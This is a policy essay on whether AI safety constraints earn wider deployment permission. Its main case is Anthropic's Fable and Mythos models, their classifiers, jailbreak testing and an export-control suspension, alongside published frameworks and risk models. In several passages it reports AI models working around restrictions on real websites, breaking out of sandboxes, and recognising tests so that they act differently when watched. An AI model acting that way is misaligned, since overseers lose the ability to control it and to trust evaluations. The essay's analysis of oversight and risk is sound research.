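Even a real negative alignment tax might not make the world safer. Suppose developers could build a dangerous, highly capable AI in 10 years and a safe one in 12. Then a discovery in alignment research makes all AI work more productive and takes two years off both. The research has paid for itself commercially, but the safe system still arrives two years after the dangerous one, and everyone has less time to prepare.

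A commenter made this distinction in general terms, and Berg and colleagues agreed. They said it was why they wanted techniques that make the safe system more capable, rather than just any capability gain from alignment research. A harsher critic argued that training on human feedback had already made things worse, because it hides faults that would otherwise be visible and makes AI more profitable, which leads companies to build more of it. Berg and colleagues answered that companies would push ahead anyway, and that without such training the leading models would tell anyone who asked how to make anthrax.

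Their answer works for present misuse but does less to address the worry about timing. It treats the speed of AI development as fixed, even though human feedback helped turn language models into products that now attract enormous investment. When an alignment method makes a model more capable, developers have a reason to use it, but no reason to hold back a system that remains dangerous afterward. A rule about which systems they may release can give them that reason, even when the safeguards it requires make the model slightly worse.

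## Safeguards as a condition for releasing frontier models

In April 2026 Anthropic applied a rule of this kind to itself. It offered its language model Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected organizations that defend important systems. Anthropic said at the time that it hoped to offer models this capable to all its users once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) puts the first group of recipients at about 150 organizations, and TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that it later grew to several hundred.

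On June 9, Anthropic released a new model of the same class in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had new safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some of those safeguards lifted, available only to the organizations that already had access. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that Anthropic had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a model publicly in under three months.

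The sequence looks much like the bank's. A gatekeeper limits a system to a pilot, states its requirements, and widens the scope once they are met. But here the developer and the gatekeeper are the same company.

### What Fable's users gave up

Fable's main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the two versions, describes how they work for cybersecurity. A detector reads the model's internal activations on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second language model, which helps decide whether to block it. When a request is blocked in Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

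At launch the classifiers covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but some users could have been affected far more often. If 4% of Fable's users were biologists and nearly all their questions went to Opus, the average could still be below 5%, even though the biologists would get almost no benefit from Fable.

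Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, because a classifier that allows only clearly safe requests misses fewer dangerous ones. Suppose users send a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. A narrow classifier might catch 90 of the dangerous requests and block 2,000 harmless ones, while a broad one might catch 99 and block 20,000. Stopping nine more dangerous requests would mean blocking 18,000 more harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company chose an unusually broad setting "in the interest of making the model's other capabilities widely available", which comes close to saying that the restriction is what allowed the wider release.

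Business customers also lost some privacy, since Anthropic began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to look for misuse.

Another safeguard limited help with building frontier AI models. At first, Fable gave weaker answers to such requests without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but critics objected that people expect a tool either to do what they ask or to tell them that it won't, according to Fortune (2026). Two days after the launch, Anthropic apologized and made the limit visible, Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Customers also help decide what a model is used for, and a safeguard that reassures the developer can make them trust the model less.

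Whether Fable's users gained or lost overall depends on what they would have had otherwise. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argued that without the safeguards people would have used Opus all the time instead of in about 5% of cases, because Mythos was never the alternative. This is the right comparison if Anthropic would have kept Mythos restricted.

### How good the evidence was

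Anthropic had fairly strong evidence that the safeguards worked. In one test, the unprotected model tried to exploit 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser and gained full control on more than half. Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at the same test, although they took an average of 27 turns. Because the classifiers caught cybersecurity work so consistently, Anthropic concluded that Fable was no more useful to an attacker than Opus 4.8, which was already public.

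A determined attacker would try to get around the classifiers. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behavior, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress toward one in a brief test. These results are evidence that the safeguards lower risk, as premise three requires, though Anthropic ran most of the testing itself.

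### Eighteen days without Fable

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either version. It acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both versions for everyone.

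Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A US government testing center examined the old and new safeguards and agreed, by Anthropic's account, that they were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

This is better evidence for premise two, that gatekeepers widen a system's scope when they see credible evidence of safety, because the gatekeeper was outside the company. It is much less clear that the new classifier made anyone safer. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the classifier blocked some harmless requests from Fable's users to keep attackers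 from getting something they could easily get elsewhere. The government may also have been persuaded mainly by these tests, in which case the classifier wasn't what restored access.

On June 26, the government approved the return of Mythos 5, the less protected version, for a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on Fable four days later. Mythos probably came first because officials knew who those organizations were. The Decoder reported that Mythos was still limited to approved US organizations after Fable returned worldwide.

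Along with a classifier, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them, computing power for government research and faster warnings about new jailbreaks. Similarly, a lender can ask for new terms after a company breaches a loan covenant. A developer that wins permission by pointing to its safeguards can lose it when someone finds even a small flaw in them.

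To make such decisions more predictable, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would have scored low on the first measure.

### Looser safeguards, same access

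Anthropic spent the next few months reducing the number of harmless requests it blocked. In August it cut biology blocks on Fable by about 85% but still barred research with obvious dangerous uses (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Fable 5.1, released in September, was better at cybersecurity, so Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin. It still blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 had at launch.

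Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic writes that Fable's safeguards are what "allows us to make it available to all users". Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

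By then access depended on both who the customer was and what the customer wanted to do:

| Customer | Access |
|---|---|
| Subscribers and developers | Fable 5.2, with flagged cybersecurity requests usually going to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5 |
| Organizations that pass a check for cybersecurity or life sciences work | Mythos 5.2, with looser safeguards for that work |
| Large businesses that haven't passed a check | Mythos 5.2 only inside Claude Security, a tool that scans code for flaws |

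Anthropic cut the number of requests it blocked without narrowing Fable's scope, so stricter safeguards don't always win more permission. The company says its classifiers became better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, which let it block less without taking more risk. Permission depends on confidence that dangerous requests won't get through, and blocking harmless ones is a side effect that better engineering can reduce.

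### The price in benchmark points

Since Fable and Mythos are the same model, comparing their scores shows what the safeguards cost. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a software developer's blog post, draws attention to Anthropic's results for version 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult technical tasks:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% |
| Fable 5.1 | 55.8% |
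| Opus 5 | 52.3% |

Anthropic attributed the 5.1-point gap between Mythos and Fable, equivalent to a little over three of the 66 tasks, to tasks on which its earlier, less precise cybersecurity safeguards had intervened. paddo points out that the benchmark covers subjects such as physics simulation, formal proofs and computer-aided design, but no cybersecurity, so the whole loss came from false alarms.

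This is a performance tax of about 8%. The earlier break-even formula gives a rough idea of whether the safeguards were worth it, if scores are used to measure the value of Mythos (the unconstrained model), Fable (the constrained one), and Opus (what people would otherwise use). Mythos scores 8.6 points higher than Opus and Fable scores 3.5 points higher, so the safeguards are worth accepting if they multiply the number of users by at least 8.6/3.5, or about 2.5. Expanding access from several hundred organizations to the general public easily does that.

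Having two versions makes the condition even easier to meet. The bank's constraint also cost it money on applications that its new model would have handled anyway. Anthropic avoided most of this kind of loss because the organizations it already trusted could use Mythos. Everyone else gains as long as Fable is worth more to them than Opus. This was uncertain on Terminal-Bench, where the 3.5-point gap could be luck because each score has a standard error of about 2 points. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports clearer results from November. With safeguards on, Fable 5.2 beat the newer Opus 5.5 on all but one of the scores that compare them, including 69.9% to 62.3% on a test of long programming tasks.

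So premise four, that the wider scope is worth more than the lost performance, looks sound for Anthropic and most of its customers. But that comparison leaves out harm to everyone else, such as a hospital attacked by someone who has broken Fable's safeguards. The chance of such an attack grows with the number of people who have access.

### What the published frameworks require

The largest AI developers have published frameworks that tie release to safeguards. In these frameworks, the developer generally names a dangerous ability, describes a worrying level of it, and commits to having certain protections in place before releasing a model that reaches that level.

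Anthropic has two such documents, a Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached it and applied the matching protections, including classifiers and security against model theft.

The safeguards that separated Fable from Mythos were less closely tied to the thresholds. A higher biological threshold concerns weapons that nobody has made before, and Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of it, though much less clearly than earlier models had. In cybersecurity, Anthropic put Mythos 5 in the lower of two risk tiers. It still added new safeguards in both areas because the results worried it. The written rules therefore only partly explain why Fable needed these safeguards before release, and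 Anthropic's own judgment was a large part of the reason.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity. For "Critical" capability, it also requires them during development. An internal group reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leaders, who decide. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This matters for the argument that safeguards widen what a system is allowed to do, because they don't explain a release that OpenAI would have allowed anyway because of competition.

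Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company similarly reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a critical capability level. A safety case is a detailed argument, with evidence, that the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release the model, but they and the reviewers work for the same company.

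Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic usually makes good decisions about its thresholds but objects to how it makes them. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* describes the process as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes", without clearly stating what result would have crossed the line. One example is the threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic had found Mythos 5 below this threshold partly because the company had seen no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. By November the outside evaluator METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Anthropic still decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz disagreed.

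A bank's compliance staff can point to an examiner who may later check their work. Without such an examiner, a company that badly wants to release a model can interpret an unclear threshold in its own favor.

### Checking the user

In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a program that widens access for security work by checking identities. Individuals can verify who they are, and companies can apply on behalf of their teams. Verified users can then do defensive work that might otherwise trigger the safeguards, though OpenAI's usage rules still apply. Anthropic's verification programs also let some users do more, but they rely on applications from organizations.

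A request to find flaws in software looks much the same whether it comes from the software's owner or a thief, so a classifier that is given only the request has to block both or allow both. Identity checks add some of the missing information about who is asking, and they also make users who cause harm easier to trace.

Identity checks don't make the model any safer, however. Verified users get more access because of evidence about themselves, so this is a poor example of a constraint on the model widening what it is allowed to do. Identity checks can also fail when someone steals a verified account, and they shut out honest researchers who can't or won't prove who they are. But if Anthropic had been able to check nationality in June, it might have kept Fable running for Americans instead of suspending it for everyone.

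### A coding agent that asks less often

Something similar happens with individual actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default it asks before most actions that could change something, so the programmer has to approve actions many times a day. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) describes a way to reduce these interruptions. The programmer chooses which files the agent may change and which network addresses it may reach, and the computer's operating system enforces both limits. The agent can then work freely within those limits and has to ask only when it needs something outside them.

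Anthropic reported that this reduced permission prompts by 84% in its own use. At that rate, a job that used to need 50 approvals would need about eight.

The arrangement closely resembles the cap on the branch manager's loans, which let head office delegate without changing what the manager wanted. The programmer doesn't need to know whether the agent is trustworthy, because the operating system will stop it from reaching other files whatever it tries. This also makes the evidence for premise three unusually direct, because the constraint itself rules out much of the harm the approvals were meant to prevent, as long as the limits hold and nothing valuable is inside them. With Fable, people have to trust tests of a classifier that sometimes makes mistakes.

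The 84% fall in interruptions is less impressive as evidence about gatekeepers. Anthropic designed the tool so that actions inside the limits would not need approval, so much of the fall follows from the design. The figure also measures only interruptions, not work completed or damage avoided. Programmers who see dozens of prompts a day often approve them without reading, so the check that the limits replaced may have been weak. Some had already turned the prompts off, and for them the limits narrow what the agent may do.

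### When Anthropic withdrew access

Developers can also restrict what a model is allowed to do after it behaves badly. Anthropic reported on October 9, 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

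This supports premise two from the other direction, because a gatekeeper that narrows a system's scope when the evidence is unfavorable is at least paying attention to evidence. It also shows how blunt the response can be, since the suspension covered every internal evaluation, including those where nothing had gone wrong.

The suspension has a drawback that the bank's example didn't include. A test without live internet access is less like real use, so it may miss the behavior that caused the trouble. A constraint that makes testing safer can therefore weaken the evidence a developer needs for its next release. One solution is to build realistic copies of websites, but that takes work, and a model may be able to tell they are copies.

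Anthropic still released Fable 5.2 to the public a month after the restriction on testing. Pogorelec reports that the new model was less likely to break out of its sandbox, the confined environment in which it runs, so Anthropic may have had good reasons. But the two decisions show that a company can become stricter about one use of a model while it expands another.

### Would Anthropic have released the model anyway?

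Premise one, that permission limits use, clearly held for Mythos Preview in April, since Anthropic chose who could have it. By June, computing capacity also limited use. Anthropic expected very high demand for Fable 5 and planned to remove the model from subscription plans after two weeks, then charge separately for further use until the company had more capacity.

Several other things changed between April and June. Fable 5 cost less than half as much to use as Mythos Preview, so many more people could afford it. TechCentral.ie noted that Anthropic was also preparing for a possible stock market listing. A powerful model that only a few hundred organizations can buy brings in less money than one that anyone can buy. If Anthropic had kept the model restricted much longer, a competitor might have released something similar first. Any of these could have led to a wider release with weaker safeguards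 or none.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic intended to keep to its condition for release. It stated the condition in April, before it had the safeguards, and in the month before launch it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on them. It also accepted safeguards that it knew would annoy paying customers. A company that planned to release the model regardless would have had less reason to do these things, though it might still have wanted protection against lawsuits, bad publicity and government action.

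Commercial pressure and the permission effect can also both be real. A company eager to sell a model has a strong reason to build whatever safeguards its gatekeeper requires. The permission effect is real only if the gatekeeper would have refused release without those safeguards, and nobody can observe that because Anthropic never released an unprotected Mythos-class model to the public. The export controls come closest to an outside test, but they ended with better safeguards, more evidence and new promises together, so the effect of the safeguards can't be isolated.

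Anthropic could have made its own case easier to judge by saying in April what "strong enough" meant. For example, it could have promised a general release once the safeguards caught 99% of attempts on a named set of tests and outside experts had failed to break them in 1,000 hours. Outsiders could then have checked whether the safeguards met the standard by June.

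## How far the lending argument applies to advanced AI

A lender can say in advance how accurate a model has to be because it will soon find out how accurate the model was. Some borrowers miss payments within months, and the outcome of a three-year personal loan is known by the end of its term. The worst failures of an advanced AI system may be rare or happen only once, and its developer often decides alone whether to release it. These differences affect all four premises behind the claim that a constraint can lead to wider use of a system.

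### Who can withhold permission

The first premise is that permission, not performance, limits how much people use a system. This was partly true in lending. An executive could overrule the fair lending staff, but examiners would inspect the bank's work later, and investors could refuse to buy its loans.

Companies that use AI agents are in a similar position. An agent that fixes software needs access to that software, and a more capable agent usually gets access to more of it. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that a better agent can therefore be less attractive to a company whose controls have not kept up. Suppose one agent can edit a single program, earns the company $100,000 a year and brings an expected loss of $20,000 from cyberattacks. A better agent with access to the whole network earns $150,000 but brings an expected loss of $90,000. The company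 would choose the weaker agent, which nets $80,000 rather than $60,000. If it could limit the better agent's access so that earnings fell to $140,000 and the expected loss to $30,000, that agent would net $110,000, and the company would use it because of the constraint.

The developers of the most advanced models have fewer outsiders to satisfy. In July 2026 the US government was close to finishing a voluntary framework for evaluating these models before release, but *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) noted doubts about which models it covered and whether it was really voluntary. The leading companies met officials at the White House in August to clear up the confusion (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). On September 29, six AI and chip companies signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super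 Intelligence. They agreed to four layers of safety checks, with roles for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the permission argument at the signing when he said that "safety is how trust is earned". But the accord sets no penalties, and President Trump praised it as "self-policing".

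State laws come closer to what bank examiners do. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and lets government bodies check their claims (GovAI, 2026, *Trust but Verify*). A draft Senate bill would go further and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Federal export controls already took one model, Claude Fable 5, off the market for 18 days, but the government acted only after the model was on sale.

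Developers also use models inside the company, where they generally need no outside permission. A bank earns nothing from an underwriting model until it lends to someone, but an AI developer can profit from a model it never releases by having it write code and help develop the next model. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, discusses proposals to require companies to evaluate an internal model before it helps build its successor, and asks who would set the criteria. Until such a rule exists, premise one is false for internal use, which may be the most dangerous use.

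### What a gatekeeper stands to lose

Premise two, that a gatekeeper widens a system's scope when it sees credible evidence of safety, depends on the gatekeeper's incentives. A loan buyer that trusts a bad model loses its own money. An examiner neither loses money by approving a bad model nor earns any. A developer that approves its own release collects the revenue and bears only part of the harm.

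Suppose a release would earn one of three leading developers $2 billion but add a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would cost each of the three $1 trillion. The developer's expected loss is $1 billion, so it goes ahead. The expected loss to all three is $3 billion, not counting the rest of the world. The developer would make the same decision even with perfect evidence of the risk.

Competition makes this worse. A bank that skips its fairness tests may take some customers from a careful rival, but its discrimination does not ruin that rival. An AI disaster could start at any developer and harm all of them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that share this danger while racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the race takes 18 months and carries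 a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule bound all three developers to the pace that is best for them jointly, the transition would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, so the results show how the incentives work rather than forecast what will happen. Two results bear on the permission argument. When one developer slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit is lost. Requiring every developer to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe only to about 54% if they remain free to race. Gan concludes that the White House accord's audits could lower risk but would not slow anyone down. A safety constraint that earns trust could even speed up the race if that trust brings in money that developers spend on capability.

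### Evidence about rare failures

Premise three requires the constraint to supply evidence. Lenders get this evidence mostly by waiting. If 5% of borrowers default, 10,000 loans produce about 500 defaults. The standard error of the default rate is then about 0.2 percentage points, so a lender can easily tell a 5% rate from a 6% rate.

Suppose an AI system has a 1 in a million chance of causing a disaster each time someone uses it. To be 95% confident that the true chance is no higher, a developer would need about 3 million uses without a disaster, because 0.999999 raised to the power of 3,000,000 is about 0.05. Telling a chance of 1 in a million from 1 in 2 million is even harder, because after 10 million uses the developer would expect ten disasters in one case and five in the other, and luck could easily hide the difference. Nobody would accept this way of testing anyway, since if a disaster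 is irreversible, the developer would get the first data point only after the permanent harm was done.

Developers therefore measure things they hope are related to disasters, such as how often a model obeys a harmful request or works around a restriction. Lenders also use a substitute measure when they judge a new model by old loans, but they later see which new loans default and can correct the model. An AI developer may not find out whether its substitute measure was any good until the measure fails.

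A credit model also gives the same applicant the same score whether or not an examiner is watching. Research from 2025 and 2026 shows that advanced models can often recognize a test, but the evidence on how much this changes their behavior is mixed (including Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, *EvalDetectBench*, 2026, and work reviewed in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, 2026).

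Suppose a model would misbehave in 2% of certain situations, but it recognizes 90% of the tests of those situations and behaves perfectly in those tests. Its measured rate of misbehavior will be 0.2%. The developer then adds a constraint, and the measured rate falls to 0.1%. The constraint may have halved the model's real tendency to misbehave, or it may have left that tendency at 2% and taught the model to recognize 95% of tests. A gatekeeper who sees only the test results can't tell which happened and, unlike a lender, has no later record of defaults to check.

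One outside evaluator declined to give an opinion on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). That seems the right decision, but it is awkward for developers, because once an evaluator distrusts the test, even a safe model cannot earn permission by passing it.

Limits that hold regardless of what the model is trying to do, such as the operating system's restrictions on Claude Code, avoid much of this problem. They work less well for a model that advises millions of people, because the danger is in what it tells them. A model that is very good at finding software flaws may also find one in the software that enforces the limits.

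### Safer per use, more dangerous in total

Premise four compares the value of wider use with the performance lost. A bank's profit already includes its losses from default, so more bad loans reduce it, but a developer's revenue doesn't include the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

Suppose a constraint halves the chance of a disaster per use, from 1 in a million to 1 in 2 million, and the gatekeeper responds by allowing 300,000 uses instead of 100,000. If the chance per use is *p* and there are *n* uses, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

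| | Uses | Chance per use | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 9.5% |
| Constrained, same scope | 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 4.9% |
| Constrained, wider scope | 300,000 | 1 in 2 million | 13.9% |

Total risk rises by almost half even though the constraint works as intended. It falls only if the constraint reduces the risk per use by a larger factor than permission increases the number of uses. If the number of uses tripled, the risk per use would have to be below 1 in 3 million for total risk to fall.

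Whether the wider scope is worthwhile depends on the value of the extra uses and the cost of a disaster. If the 200,000 extra uses are worth $1,000 each, they add $200 million in value. The expected number of disasters rises from 0.10 to 0.15, so the public comes out ahead if a disaster costs $1 billion, which adds $50 million in expected cost, but is worse off if a disaster costs $10 billion, which adds $500 million.

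The percentages in the table are right only if the uses are independent, so that a disaster in one use does not make a disaster in another more likely. That is doubtful for AI, because every copy of a model has the same flaws. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model has a hidden flaw, and that a flawed model causes a disaster once in every 10,000 uses. The average chance per use is still 1 in a million. But if the flaw exists, 100,000 uses are almost certain to trigger it, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 1%, and tripling the uses hardly changes it. A constraint that halves the chance of the flaw would then halve the total risk, to about 0.5%, even with three times as many uses.

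Wider use is most worrying when each use carries its own small risk, for example because each new customer might be a terrorist. It adds less risk when the danger is a flaw that would show up anyway. But such a flaw could cause disaster in many places at once, and a pilot too small to trigger it would have been much safer than either version.

A gatekeeper could prevent the increase by limiting total risk instead of risk per use. In the example with independent uses, it would let the constrained system handle 200,000 uses, which keeps the chance of a disaster at 9.5%. The developer would get twice the scope without making the public worse off. But the gatekeeper would need to know the chance of a disaster per use, and it usually won't, judging by the 3 million trouble-free uses.

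### Risk compensation

People sometimes respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk. For example, a driver might go faster after putting on a seat belt. This is called risk compensation, and it usually cancels only part of the benefit, but in a competition it can cancel all of it. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model of how this might happen with AI. Modeling Cooperation, which helped build it, describes the results in *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*.

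In the model, each company can have more safety or more performance, up to a limit set by what it knows how to build. Here is an invented example with two versions of a system:

| | Performance | Risk of disaster before a safety breakthrough | Risk after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious version | 50 | 2% | 1% |
| Powerful version | 70 | 4% | 2% |

A company that accepts a risk of up to 2% builds the cautious version before the breakthrough and the powerful version after it. Its system's performance rises by 20, and the risk stays at 2%. A reckless company was already building the powerful version before the breakthrough. If nobody can build anything with a performance above 70, the breakthrough cuts the reckless company's risk from 4% to 2%.

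This implies, oddly, that safety research may help most when companies care least about safety, because they have already pushed performance as far as it will go. More careful companies may use up a small safety improvement by pushing performance further, so only a large improvement is sure to help. Modeling Cooperation adds that an improvement could in theory raise total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions that are unlikely to hold. The model also leaves out the possibility that a breakthrough allows still more powerful systems, which would give even reckless companies room to take more risk.

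A regulator's limit can work in the same way as the careful company's limit. If a regulator allows any system with a risk of 2% or less, developers will build the most powerful system that just meets the standard. The safety breakthrough then brings the public better AI but no reduction in risk. Similarly, a bank with a more accurate model could accept riskier borrowers until its default rate returned to where it started. That can be a good outcome, since more people get loans, but it is harder to defend when nobody outside an AI company agreed to take the risk.

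Governments may behave similarly. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology such as an AI weapon. Each can use the most powerful version it can build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn. A disaster harms both states. Losing the race is less bad than a disaster, and how bad it is depends on what the paper calls enmity.

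A much simpler example shows the main result. Suppose a disaster is a loss of 1 and losing the race is a loss of 0.3. A state that waits has a 50% chance of losing the race, so its expected loss is 0.15. A state that uses the technology now will win unless it causes a disaster. If the chance of disaster is 20%, the expected loss from using the technology is 0.20, so the state waits. If safety research lowers that chance to 10%, the expected loss falls to 0.10, so the state uses the technology, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 10%. Now suppose losing the race is a loss of 0.6 because the rivals hate each other more. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.30, so the state uses the technology even when the chance of disaster is 20%, and the same research halves the risk.

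The full model behaves similarly. With enmity at 0.3, both states always use their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can hold back, and above 20% both can. Making the technology slightly safer can therefore remove the reason for restraint. Stafford and colleagues find that further safety improvements reliably help only once the technology is safe enough that both sides would use it at every stage. They also find that better safety technology sometimes increases the danger, whereas reducing enmity never does. Their results describe the least dangerous outcome the two sides could settle on, so real races could be more dangerous.

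A regulator that lets a careful developer's system do more also gives that developer an advantage over its rivals, much as a subsidy would, and this may change who is ahead. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model subsidies for computing power and find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster as unlikely as anyone wants, because the developer gets so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can increase the danger. Helping a developer that is much more worried about safety than its rivals usually reduces the danger, but helping one that is only a little more worried often increases it. A regulator that grants slightly wider permissions for slightly better safeguards could therefore do harm, at least if the resulting advantage affects developers' choices as a subsidy would.

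### A tax that changes with capability

The bank in the earlier examples could lose about 14% of its model's value per application before the constraint stopped being worthwhile. That calculation assumed that the loss from the constraint stays the same, but it may change a lot for a technology that keeps becoming more powerful.

*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) treats the safety tax as dependent on capability. At each level of capability, the tax is the spending on safety needed to avert the danger, divided by the spending on capability. A 10% tax means spending ten cents on safety for every dollar spent on capability. Some safety problems have a solution that keeps working at little cost, such as fire-resistant materials for buildings. Others, such as computer security, keep returning in new forms and require continual spending. Most technologies have problems of both kinds.

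The tax will usually start low, since a weak technology can't do much damage. It rises while researchers are still learning how to make the technology safe, then settles at whatever the known safety methods require. Cotton-Barratt thinks the height of the peak matters most to whether developers can coordinate to accept the tax, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts and where the tax settles. Safety is also a matter of degree, so each level of risk that people might accept has its own tax curve. These curves are far apart if nobody knows how hard it is to make the technology safe.

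Cotton-Barratt (2024) suggests in *AI safety tax dynamics* that the peak for AI probably comes when systems are somewhat more capable than people. Systems about as capable as people would struggle to gain enough power to threaten humanity. By the time systems are vastly more capable, researchers and their AI assistants may have worked out how to align them with little effort. In between, AI may automate capability research faster than safety research, because capability progress is easier to measure. Cotton-Barratt is not very confident about this. A commenter also doubted that even very advanced AI would reason well about questions with no clear right answer, some of which may be important for safety.

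If the safety tax has a high peak, the value of wider permission may cover the tax at every stage except the most important one. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on capability and expects wider permission to be worth $200 million. It will voluntarily accept a tax of up to 20%. If the necessary tax is 5% today, 60% at the peak and 10% afterward, the developer will pay it today and afterward, but at the peak it would be $400 million short. Permission might also be worth more at the peak, because the systems could do more valuable work. At $700 million, it would cover the whole tax. Lending doesn't show whether the tax or the value of permission would grow faster, since the danger from underwriting models doesn't rise with their accuracy.

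Developers could lower the tax by paying it only for dangerous tasks. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a forum essay, proposes reserving expensive, very safe agents for tasks that could lead to a catastrophe, which are fewer than 1% of the total. If such an agent costs ten times as much to run and handles 1% of tasks, total costs rise by only 9%. Similarly, Fable's classifiers send suspicious requests to a weaker model. The savings depend on recognizing the dangerous tasks beforehand, and a harmful plan broken into a hundred ordinary steps might go unrecognized.

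### Safety that pleases the gatekeeper

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* sets out a simple model in which a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. This limit is its safety budget. People who want more safety can either raise the budget or invent techniques that provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness.

The model fits a developer that shares its critics' worries but has to hurry, perhaps because a less careful competitor is a year behind. It also fits a developer that doesn't share those worries but will make concessions until they become too burdensome, for instance to employees who might otherwise quit, provided those employees choose the concessions. In either case, the developer will adopt whichever measures reduce risk the most for the burden they impose.

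The permission argument mostly concerns a different situation, in which the developer wants to satisfy a third party such as a regulator, an auditor or the public. Redwood Research argues that the model then breaks down, because the developer will choose the measures that satisfy that party most cheaply. Suppose a developer can afford to give up 5 points of usefulness, and either of these measures would cost exactly that:

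| | Reduction in risk | Chance that it persuades the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring of internal AI agents | 40% | 20% |
| Stricter refusals in the public chatbot | 5% | 80% |

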